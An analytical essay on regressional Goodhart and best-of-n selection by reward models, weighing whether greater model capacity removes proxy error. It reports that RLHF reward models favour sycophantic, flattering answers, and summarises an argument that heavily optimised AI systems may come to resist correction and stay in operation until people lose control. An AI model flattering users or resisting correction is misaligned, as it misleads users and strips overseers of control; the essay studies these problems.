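# Regressional Goodhart and model capacity: does a sufficiently powerful model remove proxy error?

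## What goes wrong when you choose by a noisy measure

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that occurs whenever someone picks the best of several options by an imperfect measure. Part of the highest score is usually due to error, so the option that received it tends to be worth less than the score suggests, and often it is not the best option. Regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse are older names for the same effect or close relatives of it. The effect matters in artificial intelligence because developers often select one model's outputs by the scores a second model gives them, and the second model makes mistakes. Larger models with more training data generally make fewer mistakes, which raises the question of whether a sufficiently powerful one would make the effect disappear.

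Height is a noisy measure of basketball ability. It helps, and *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) puts the average height in the NBA at around 6′7″, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. Strength, agility and coordination also matter, and the tallest man in the country is unlikely to have the most of those. A team that drafted him for his height alone would probably get a better player than if it had picked a man at random, but it would almost certainly miss the best one.

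Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures, which Garrabrant had proposed earlier. In what follows, V is the true goal, U is the proxy (the score one can observe and select by), and X = U − V is the proxy error. Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for high U selects for high X as well as high V. In the paper's simplest model, X is normally distributed noise added to V.

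In the other three mechanisms, the relationship between proxy and goal changes. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values so extreme that the usual relationship fails, as with a man nearly nine feet tall whose height comes from a glandular disorder that makes walking difficult. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as a coach would by giving players high-heeled shoes. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people with their own aims learn which proxy is in use and adapt to it, like a college player who adds two inches to his listed height.

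Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody games the measure and the measure works as it normally does. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the simplest and most fundamental of their four types because "it cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric, but this leaves open how inexact a metric has to be. They classify a familiar machine-learning failure as extremal instead, in which a model is too simple for the relationship it has to learn and selection moves into the region where the simplification matters. They do not regard this failure as a fundamental barrier to building an accurate estimator. So when the proxy is a trained model, a better model may remove part of its error, and the border between the regressional and extremal categories is less clear than the definitions suggest.

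### The Gaussian case

A scout's rating fits the equation U = V + X better than height does, because the rating estimates basketball ability in units of ability, while height is measured in inches. Suppose that true ability V is normally distributed (a bell curve) across candidates, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation of ability. Suppose also that the scout's error X is normal, with mean 0 and variance s², and independent of V. The scout is then unbiased and overrates players as often as he underrates them.

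Variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 1 + s². The covariance of V with U is just the variance of V, which is 1, because X contributes nothing to it. For normal variables the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Hence

E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²),

and the correlation between U and V is 1/√(1 + s²).

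If s² = 1, error varies across candidates as much as ability does, and on average half of any rating is error. A player rated 4 has an expected ability of 2. If s² = 0.25, expected ability is four fifths of the rating, so a player rated 4 has an expected ability of 3.2. This happens even though the scout is unbiased. His errors average to zero over all the players he rates, but the players with high ratings are disproportionately those he overrated.

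Lewis gives a more intuitive account of why the highest scores and the best outcomes often belong to different people, and his title, "the tails come apart", has become a common name for this. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Perhaps ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, too few for any of them to be likely to be even two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. But around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and some of them will also be very conscientious. Those few end up richer than anyone in the group of ten. On a scatter plot of wealth against intelligence, the points fill an ellipse, and since an ellipse has no sharp corner, the point furthest to the right is not the highest point.

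In this toy example, the group of ten is still richer *on average* than the group of 500. Someone who knew only the intelligence scores and wanted to bet on the richest person should still bet on the smartest. Lewis makes the same point about charities and careers, arguing that the top-rated one is unlikely to be the best but is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is best.

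### Two losses in a choice among 1,000

Suppose the team now rates n candidates and signs the one with the highest rating, a procedure researchers call best-of-n. The outcome also depends on the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This average has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000. The most able of 1,000 players therefore has a true ability of 3.24 on average.

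When s² = 1, ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the top rating averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. By the formula above, the player who earned it is worth half of that on average, or 2.29. That is 2.29 below his rating and 0.95 below the best player in the pool. With a better scout, at s² = 0.25, the top rating averages 3.62 and the player who earned it is worth 2.90 on average. That is 0.72 below his rating and 0.34 below the best player.

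*Disappointment* is how far the chosen option falls short of its score, and *regret* is how far it falls short of the best available option. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A scout who overrates every player by exactly three units still ranks them perfectly, so his team has three units of disappointment and no regret. When s² = 1, a manager who halved every rating would on average get what he expected from the winner, but he would still sign the same player and his regret would still be 0.95.

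*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws this distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one with the best result. It shows that disappointment (which it calls the "selective" winner's curse) minus regret always equals the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. In the example with s² = 1, these differences are 2.29 − 0.95 and 4.58 − 3.24, and both equal 1.34. Regret depends only on which option wins, not on its score. It is mostly what matters to a firm that has already decided to launch something, but a firm that must weigh the launch against its cost needs to know how large the disappointment will be.

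Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the first kind of loss. They had Alibaba's Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better than the existing instructions on a small set of test questions. They also tested the instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score overstated accuracy on the 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

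More data made the measure more accurate and reduced disappointment, as the formula predicts, but it did not reliably lead to better final instructions. A larger selection set led to greater real gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The one-shot Gaussian model fits this case only loosely, because the loops reused the same questions for many rounds, which the model leaves out.

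### What happens as the number of candidates grows

In the Gaussian model, the winner's expected true value is m/√(1 + s²), the expected disappointment is m·s²/√(1 + s²), and the expected regret is m·(1 − 1/√(1 + s²)), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normals. Each is m times a factor that depends only on s², so at fixed noise all three grow in the same proportion as n increases.

Textbooks often approximate m by √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-n selection, uses the formula as an upper bound and notes that the gap closes as n goes to infinity. The gap closes slowly, though. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed m as 2.25 for n = 50, where the approximation gives 2.80, and as 4.86 for n = 1,000,000, where it gives 5.26. They recommend giving up the approximation unless n is "fantastically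 large". It does show that m keeps rising with n, but more and more slowly.

| Candidates | Error variance s² | Best value on offer | Winner's true value | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
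| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

Both losses increase down each half of the table, and so does the true value of the winner. In this model, the only reason to stop early is to save the resources needed to draw more candidates. The team that looks at a million players overestimates its signing by more than the team that looks at 50, but it also gets a much better player. However many candidates there are, the winner's true value is about 71% of the best candidate's when s² = 1 and about 89% when s² = 0.25.

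The table also indicates how much accuracy helps. The team would need to rate roughly 27,000 players instead of 1,000 to reach a true value of 2.90 with the poorer scout.

The chance of picking the best candidate, however, falls as n grows. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, a correlation of about 0.92 gives even odds that the top scorer among some 190 candidates is also the best. The scout with s² = 1 (correlation 0.71) gets even odds with about six candidates, and the scout with s² = 0.25 (correlation 0.89) gets them with a little under 60. For any correlation below 1, the probability eventually approaches 1/n, the odds of a random draw. The winner's average value still rises with n, though, and a near miss among a million candidates is still a very good candidate.

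The conclusion that harder selection always helps depends on assumptions that can fail. One is that the winner competes only with other candidates. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, the winner also had to improve on the existing instructions, and after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites did. They consider an extreme case in which all rewrites are equally good and all slightly worse than the existing version. If each round uses fresh test questions, a loop that accepts any higher score will eventually accept a rewrite that scored higher by luck. Each such acceptance looks like progress, but real performance gradually declines.

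Another assumption is that the error has the same spread for good and bad options. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers normal error whose spread depends on the true value, which lies within a limited range. As n grows, the winner's true value approaches the value at which the spread is widest, because that is where the highest scores come from. If the measure is least reliable on bad options, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. Normality is also an assumption, and heavy-tailed error, in which extreme mistakes are comparatively common, can overturn the result even when the spread is constant.

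### When the measure is a trained model

Developers of language models make this kind of choice on a very large scale. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people are too slow to read every answer a model might give. So developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which is the proxy U. The actual quality of the answer is V.

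A reward model's error varies from one answer to the next, but in ordinary use the model gives the same answer the same score every time. Everyday noise is different: a bathroom scale may show a slightly different weight each morning. The mathematics of selection applies to both kinds of error, since it requires only that some answers in the pool score higher than they deserve. But measuring again and taking the average, which can reduce the scale's error, does not reduce the reward model's.

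Once there is a reward model, best-of-n needs no further training. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers on its own. Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers compare the two methods by *KL divergence*. A language model and its way of choosing answers together define a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible answers. KL divergence is calculated over the answers that the optimised policy gives. Each answer's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the original policy, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy moves away from the original.

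For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits to Beirami and colleagues. The bound is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, so multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand only roughly doubles it. Since m grows roughly as √(2 ln n), the gain in true value and the two losses all rise approximately with the square root of the KL divergence in the Gaussian model. The number of candidates and the KL divergence both measure *selection pressure*, meaning how hard one optimises the proxy.

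Best-of-n is more limited than reinforcement learning because it can only return answers that the original policy generates. If an error in the reward model affects only one in ten million of those answers, a sample of 1,000 will almost never include one.

*Model capacity* is the range of functions that a model can represent. Researchers often gauge it by the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A reward model with little capacity might learn little more than that people tend to prefer longer answers. One with more capacity could learn to tell a thorough answer from a padded one. In the Gaussian model, this kind of improvement lowers s². For small s², disappointment is about m·s² and regret is about half of that. At s² = 0.01, a choice among 1,000 candidates has a disappointment of 0.03 and a regret of 0.016, which few people would bother to correct. If capacity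 and data could reduce s² to zero, both losses would vanish for any fixed number of candidates.

### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) questions whether regressional Goodhart belongs in Garrabrant's taxonomy. Its example is a version of the basketball case in which the best player is only 6′3″ and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The post argues that if the lesson is that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure, everyone already knew that. It also argues that the example does not fit the usual statements of Goodhart's law, such as that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, because height was a decent but imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected on it and remains one among the very tall. The author would prefer to keep the term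 for failures beyond this "irreducible error".

The Gaussian model bears the objection out on its main point. The expected value of an option is u/(1 + s²) at every score, so a high score is no less reliable, proportionally, than a middling one. The absolute gap widens only because the scores get bigger. (The correlation between score and value does drop within a group selected for high scores, as the post acknowledges, but this is a side effect of looking at a narrow range.)

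The post itself concedes the best reply, which is that people expect less error than there is and find it unintuitive that the highest scorer on a measure is often not the best at what it measures. A correlation of 0.71 between a scout's ratings and players' ability sounds strong, and few managers would guess that half of the highest of his 1,000 ratings is error, or that he has a better than even chance of missing the best player in a pool of more than half a dozen. The post suggests that "regressional Goodhart" could sensibly mean an error larger than one would naively expect from a strong correlation.

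"Irreducible" here means irreducible for a given measure. A scout who sees only a list of heights can't account for the rest of a player's ability, but he can reduce his error by watching the games.

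## The case that a sufficiently powerful model removes the error

When the proxy is a trained model, some of its error comes from the model's limits, which developers can reduce. Krakovna and Kumar, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), link regressional Goodhart to these limits. They start from an existing scheme with three descriptions of an AI system's purpose. The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the objective the designer states, and the *revealed specification* is the objective inferred from the system's behaviour. They add a *model specification* between the ideal and design specifications, which is "the best proxy within a chosen formalism". For a reward model, that would be the most accurate scoring function that a network of the chosen size can represent.

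On one account, regressional Goodhart is the gap between the ideal specification and the model specification. If the best function in the model class peaks at a different point from the true goal, an agent that maximises that function will miss the true optimum. Extremal Goodhart is the gap between the model specification and the design specification. Examples include an agent in a boat race that goes in circles, hitting the same reward blocks, instead of following the track, and an objective that has the same value whether or not a vase gets broken.

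If regressional Goodhart is the distance between the true goal and the best function in a class, then a richer class should reduce it, and a class that contains the true goal should eliminate it. Krakovna and Kumar do not draw this conclusion. They want the designer to find a model simple enough to work with that can still "approximate the ideal specification well", which does not require a perfect approximation. They do not discuss the amount of training data. They also doubt their own distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart, because a poorly chosen model class could deviate from the ideal in systematic ways and produce extremal effects.

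*Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, a post by Mateusz, comes closer to the claim, arguing that an agent maximising expected utility can run into Goodhart problems only through ignorance or computational limits. An agent that knew every relevant fact about how actions, the target and its measurements are related could, in principle, work out which action has the highest expected value. The post considers random noise added to the target relatively mild because it does not change which action is best. However, this argument concerns an ideal reasoner and does not establish how close a trained model can get.

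### Where a trained model's error comes from

Statistical learning theory divides a trained model's excess error into parts with different remedies. The version in Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compares four functions. The best possible prediction from the input is f\*, and the best function in the chosen class is f₁. The function in the class that best fits the n training examples is f₂, and f₃ is the function that training actually returns. If E(f) is the expected loss of f on new data, then

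E(f₃) − E(f\*) = [E(f₁) − E(f\*)] + [E(f₂) − E(f₁)] + [E(f₃) − E(f₂)].

Averaged over possible training sets, the brackets are the *approximation error*, the *estimation error* and the *optimisation error*. Capacity reduces the approximation error, data the estimation error, and computation the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet also list the typical side effects:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
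|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model class | Falls | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| More training examples | No change | Falls | Varies | Rises |
| More exact optimisation | No change | No change | Falls | Rises |

Computing time links the three. A developer with plenty of data but little computing time may do better by optimising roughly over many examples than by optimising exactly over a few. In their analysis, methods that adjust the model after each example were worst at minimising the training loss but best at predicting new data.

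The rise in estimation error in the top row is a problem for the claim that capacity suffices, because it might cancel out the larger model's reduction in approximation error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this trade-off suggests learning should be impossible for some architectures used in practice, but that the theory does not prove this. The bounds behind the trade-off are upper limits on a large model's error, and its actual error may be much lower. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) cites several studies in which larger neural networks reduced both kinds of error.

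More recent theory explains part of this. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews guarantees that depend on the magnitude of a network's weights instead of their number. These guarantees can remain meaningful when a network has more parameters than training examples. So the top row describes a common tendency, and enlarging a reward model does not necessarily increase its estimation error.

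### The limit of unlimited capacity and data

Suppose people rate answers on a numerical scale and a developer trains a model to predict the ratings by minimising the squared difference. Let y be the rating of an answer x. The expected loss of any scoring function f splits in two:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − E[y | x])²] + E[(E[y | x] − f(x))²].

The cross term is zero because the deviations of an answer's ratings from their average cancel out. The loss is then the variance of the ratings around that average, which doesn't depend on f, plus the squared distance between f and the average rating. The loss is therefore lowest when f(x) equals the average rating of x.

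Suppose that each rating is the true value V plus noise that averages zero for every answer, such as slips of the mouse or passing moods. The average rating is then V. A model with the capacity to represent V, unlimited data from the right distribution and perfect optimisation converges to V, even though every rating it learned from was wrong. The proxy error X is then zero for every answer, so selecting answers by the model's score causes no disappointment or regret.

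A model can do this without many ratings of the same answer by pooling ratings of similar answers. Its score for a new answer reflects thousands of earlier judgements.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) accepts that a trained model would satisfy its objective under these ideal conditions, but argues that these conditions never hold. The argument that a powerful model removes the error also requires the average rating to equal V, because a model will learn a systematic labelling error as well as it learns anything else.

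Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, with a different loss function. The ideal model then learns the true probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. Recovering V from those probabilities requires a further assumption about how they depend on the difference in V between the two answers.

The argument is useful even if some error remains. Let s be the model's root-mean-square error on the distribution from which the n candidates are drawn. The winner's squared error is at most the sum of all the candidates' squared errors, which averages n·s², so average disappointment is at most s√n. Regret is at most the winner's error minus the best candidate's error, so by the same reasoning its average is at most s√(2n).

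These bounds hold for error of any shape, including error that depends on the true value. With 1,000 candidates and s = 0.001, disappointment is at most 0.032 standard deviations of true value and regret at most 0.045. So for any fixed number of candidates, a sufficiently accurate model makes both losses as small as one likes. But the bounds grow with n, so a model accurate enough to choose among 1,000 candidates may not be accurate enough to choose among a billion.

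How much capacity and data a model needs to be sufficiently accurate is a separate question. Classical theorems reviewed by Jiao and colleagues show that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one wants, given enough neurons and a suitable activation function. These theorems don't specify how many neurons are enough. Other results in the review give approximation rates, which depend heavily on the function.

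One result guarantees that a network with p parameters can approximate a function with k bounded derivatives and d inputs to a worst-case error proportional to p^(−k/d), apart from logarithmic factors. For learning such a function from n noisy examples, the review gives a squared error proportional to n^(−2k/(2k+d)). With two derivatives and 20 inputs, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many parameters by the first formula and 64 times as many examples by the second. These multiples grow with the number of inputs, and an answer from a language model has far more than 20 relevant features.

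Functions with the right structure are much easier to approximate. If a function meets a condition on its frequencies introduced by the statistician Andrew Barron, squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons halves it. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. The case for capacity is therefore strongest if the quality of an answer depends on its text in a similarly regular way.

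### What limited capacity costs

In the Gaussian example, the scout's high ratings were too high on average. A model with too little capacity makes different errors, because fitting it by squared loss would remove that pattern if rescaling its predictions could do so.

Suppose the model class is closed under rescaling and adding a constant. This means that if the class contains f, it also contains a + b·f for any numbers a and b. Many neural networks satisfy this condition because their last step multiplies by adjustable weights and adds an adjustable constant. Let f be the function in the class with the lowest expected squared loss. Then no choice of a and b can improve

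E[(V − a − b·f)²],

and the minimum must be at a = 0 and b = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives E[V − f] = 0, so the scores are right on average. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives E[(V − f)·f] = 0. Together these imply

Cov(V, f) = Var(f).

The slope of the regression of V on f, Cov(V, f)/Var(f), is therefore 1. The best straight-line prediction of an answer's true value from its score is the score itself, however crude the model. The result is the same if the developer fits noisy ratings instead of V, provided the noise averages zero for each answer.

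The scout's ratings fail this test. At s² = 1 their mean squared error is 1, and halving them would reduce it to 0.5. Any fitting procedure that could halve the ratings would do so.

Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of clarity and correctness, which are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 0.5. A small reward model can represent clarity but not correctness, so the best it can do is score clarity alone. The top score among 1,000 answers then averages 3.24 × √0.5 = 2.29. The winner's correctness averages 0, so its true value also averages 2.29, and there is no disappointment. But the best of the 1,000 answers has a true value of 3.24 on average, so regret is 0.95. This equals the regret from the scout with s² = 1, whose winner fell 2.29 short of his rating.

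In this example, the only harm from limited capacity is regret, but that conclusion depends on V and f being jointly normal. A slope of 1 means that the errors cancel over the range of scores as a whole, whereas best-of-n needs the scores to be right at the top. Joint normality makes these two conditions equivalent, but in general they are not.

Suppose longer answers are better up to a point and then become worse. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, with L normally distributed, and let the answer's true value be V = L − 0.25(L² − 1), which peaks at L = 2. A model that can represent only straight lines will learn f = L, and the regression of V on f has a slope of exactly 1. Yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is the longest one, with a score of about 3.24 and a true value of about 0.84. Among a million answers, the highest-scoring one would be worse than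 an answer picked at random.

Manheim and Garrabrant would call this failure extremal. It is also a gap between the true goal and the best function in the class, which Krakovna and Kumar call regressional. Their doubt about the line between the two categories is justified here, because limited capacity can produce either effect, depending on which part of the true goal the model leaves out.

A richer class removes this kind of disappointment before it removes regret. If the class allows any adjustment of the score, not only a change of scale, the best fit must be *calibrated*, meaning that E[V | f] = f at every score. Otherwise, replacing each score with the average value of the answers that receive it would lower the loss. When a calibrated model scores independent candidates from the training distribution, the winner's expected value equals its score for any number of candidates.

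*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a stronger version for neural networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The proof uses a lemma from earlier work, which considers a function of the input and the model's prediction. If the product of this function and the model's remaining error averages β, adding β times the function to the prediction lowers the squared loss by at least β². A network whose loss is close to the minimum cannot have a large β, because a somewhat larger network could include the correction. The theorem applies to network sizes at which enlarging the network this way would improve the loss only a little.

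Calibration therefore requires much less than the limit argument does. A model that can correct its own scores may be right on average about the value of the candidates it selects long before it can identify the best one.

### Fitting the noise

Both derivations concern the function with the lowest *expected* loss. A developer has only a finite sample, and the function that fits the sample best also fits some of its noise.

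A model with enough capacity can store a separate score for every answer in a fixed pool. Suppose true values V have variance 1, and each answer has a single rating with noise of variance 1. The best fit reproduces the ratings, so every score is V plus independent noise. The model then has the same errors as the scout with s² = 1, and the true value of the highest-scoring answer among 1,000 is on average 2.29 below its score. More capacity cannot help, because the model already fits the data perfectly. With four ratings per answer, s² drops to 0.25 and the average shortfall to 0.72. With 100 ratings, the shortfall is 0.03.

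The problem can't be detected in the training data, because the derivation of the slope holds for sample averages as well as true averages. A regression of the training ratings on the fitted scores therefore always has a slope of 1. Only fresh ratings would show that the true slope is 0.5.

More generally, suppose the fitted score is f₁ + N, where f₁ is the best function in the class and N is noise from the sample that is uncorrelated with both f₁ and V. The slope on new data is then

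Var(f₁) / (Var(f₁) + Var(N)).

For an ordinary linear model with d weights and n training examples, Var(N) is roughly the label noise variance times d/n when n is much larger than d. With 1,000 weights and a noise variance of 1, Var(N) is about 0.1 for 10,000 examples and about 0.01 for 100,000. Adding weights without adding data makes disappointment worse if the extra weights do not represent anything new about the true value.

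Optimisation error can work in the opposite direction. If training stops when the scores have reached only 80% of their proper scale, the slope is 1.25 and the winner is worth more than its score. The penalties on large weights that developers use to limit overfitting can have a similar effect.

### Classical and Berkson error

Epidemiologists have long had names for these two patterns because they study how disease depends on exposures they cannot measure exactly. In *classical* error, the measured value equals the true value plus independent noise, as with an imprecise radiation meter. In *Berkson* error, the true value equals the measured value plus noise that is independent of the measured value. This typically happens when researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average exposure.

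*Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that used an area average for people without individual measurements. If the averages are exact and exposure varies by the same amount within each area, the error is purely Berkson and does not bias the slope of a simple linear regression. Classical error flattens the slope, multiplying it by the *reliability ratio*, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones. For the scout's ratings, this ratio is 1/(1 + s²), and multiplying a rating by it gives the player's expected ability.

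A model with too little capacity resembles the area averages, while a model that has memorised noise resembles the faulty meter. The low-capacity model cannot distinguish between certain answers, so it gives them all the same score, which is their average value if the model fits well. A scout who knew only players' heights could rate each player at the average ability of men of his height. He would be right about his signings on average but would still miss most of the best players.

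*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* notes that true exposure varies more than measured exposure under Berkson error and less under classical error. Similarly, the clarity model's scores have half the variance of true quality, while the memorised ratings have twice the variance. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. A developer who used either one to choose among 1,000 answers would get an answer worth 2.29 on average, but an answer chosen by its memorised rating would have an average rating of 4.58.

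*Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* points out that Berkson error, like classical error, makes a study less able to detect an effect, even though only classical error flattens the slope. Regret is the corresponding loss when choosing between options, because it depends on how well the scores separate good candidates from better ones.

Real measurements often contain both types of error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* estimated that the error in its data was 43% classical and 57% Berkson for fine particles, and 33% classical and 67% Berkson for nitrogen dioxide. A reward model with limited capacity and limited data will also have both. Comparing its scores with fresh ratings can expose the classical error, which pushes the slope below 1. But a slope of 1 is compatible with any amount of Berkson error, so a developer who finds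 this slope still doesn't know how much better the best available answer was.

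## The case that some error survives any model

Manheim, co-author of the fourfold classification of Goodhart effects, writes in his blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) that the regressional effect must occur when someone optimises without limit for a fixed metric that correlates imperfectly with the goal. He credits the point to Garrabrant.

This claim concerns a given metric, so it does not settle whether training could raise the correlation to 1. Imperfect correlation also does not guarantee either regret or disappointment. If V is normal, a score equal to V cubed has a correlation of only 0.77 with V, but it ranks every option correctly and so causes no regret. The reward model that scored clarity alone had a correlation of 0.71 and caused no disappointment.

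Manheim writes that the resulting mistakes of overoptimisation "should be avoidable" if people limit how hard a system optimises, for instance by having it stop at a good-enough option, or if they keep correcting the metric through oversight.

### Three training errors and a misspecified goal

Maier and colleagues make a similar case for trained models. They use the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. The assumption holds only if approximation, estimation and optimisation error are all zero, because none can be negative and cancel another. They argue that none reaches zero in practice, because networks and datasets are finite and developers often deliberately stop training early.

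Maier and colleagues consider the finite dataset the most consequential of these limits because it changes the objective being optimised. Far more functions fit a finite sample than are correct on every input, and training may produce one that relies on an accidental pattern. For example, a vision model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Maier and colleagues expect inputs that expose such mistakes to persist as models and datasets grow.

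Even a model that satisfied its objective perfectly would have a second problem, called misspecification. Training needs an explicit function, but people's preferences are vague and depend on context. People and cultures also disagree about what is truthful or ethical. Even one person's choices often violate the consistency axioms that a utility function requires. A reward model learned from feedback has this problem as well as the three training errors, so it can be far from the true goal even when its training error is guaranteed to be small.

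Maier and colleagues expect continued optimisation of increasingly autonomous, general-purpose AI systems to favour behaviour that is useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation and resisting correction, until people lose control. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity. The second measure conflicts with the case for capacity, which recommends increasing it.

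### From nonzero to harmful

The three training errors show that capacity does not remove proxy error completely. Capacity and data might still make the error too small to matter, because for any fixed number of candidates, a small enough error makes both losses tiny.

Maier and colleagues connect error to harm with theorems about the limit of extreme selection, where only the very highest scores remain. In that limit, the outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the error or in the true goal. They grant that selection continues to help in a "benign" regime, but argue that developers cannot tell in advance which regime they are in, since nobody can write down the true goal. They also think the benign regime is unlikely, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and error can grow in any of them.

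Neither argument is enough reason to expect harm. Not knowing which regime applies doesn't make the harmful one more likely, and having many sources of error doesn't necessarily make extreme errors common, because a sum of any number of independent normal errors is still normal. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, and a result about the limit may have little bearing on a choice among 1,000 answers. Maier and colleagues themselves call the harmful regime only a "plausible default", which is weak support for calling a limit necessary.

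Misspecification is the stronger part of their case, because it need not shrink as the model improves. For a reward model, two important sources of misspecification are systematic labelling error and hidden information.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters consistently score padded answers half a point too high. The average rating of an answer x is then V(x) + b(x), where b is the *systematic labelling error*. With enough capacity and data, a model trained on these ratings converges to V + b instead of V, so a better model reproduces b more exactly.

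Training on comparisons has the same problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any function. For each pair of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the belief, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the formula used in training, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

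The learned reward can favour correction even when a majority of raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine weak corrections with probability 0.6, but to a tenth, excellent correction with probability only 0.01. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they compared 64 agreeing answers with 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. However, public reward models also have training errors, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the bias toward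 agreement came from raters.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then compared which versions people and models chose as better. The models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. This part of the error comes from the models, and better training might remove it.

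Their results for lists look more like labelling error. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15% of the test cases. If lists improve answers less than the raters' choices imply, the models have accurately learned the raters' mistake.

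People in the same experiment chose the flattering version only about half the time. By contrast, participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic advice as higher in quality and had more trust in the model that gave it, although the advice made them less inclined towards prosocial behaviour. The paper included two experiments with 1,604 people in total, and in one of them participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labelling bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then holds the same misconceptions as the prompt's writer. The difference between the two results fits this conjecture, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

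There is also evidence that better models don't always copy mistakes more exactly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the results suggested that larger student models might be worse at imitating the weak supervisor's errors. A model that already understands a task well may learn from flawed labels which task the trainer wants, and then give more accurate answers than the labels.

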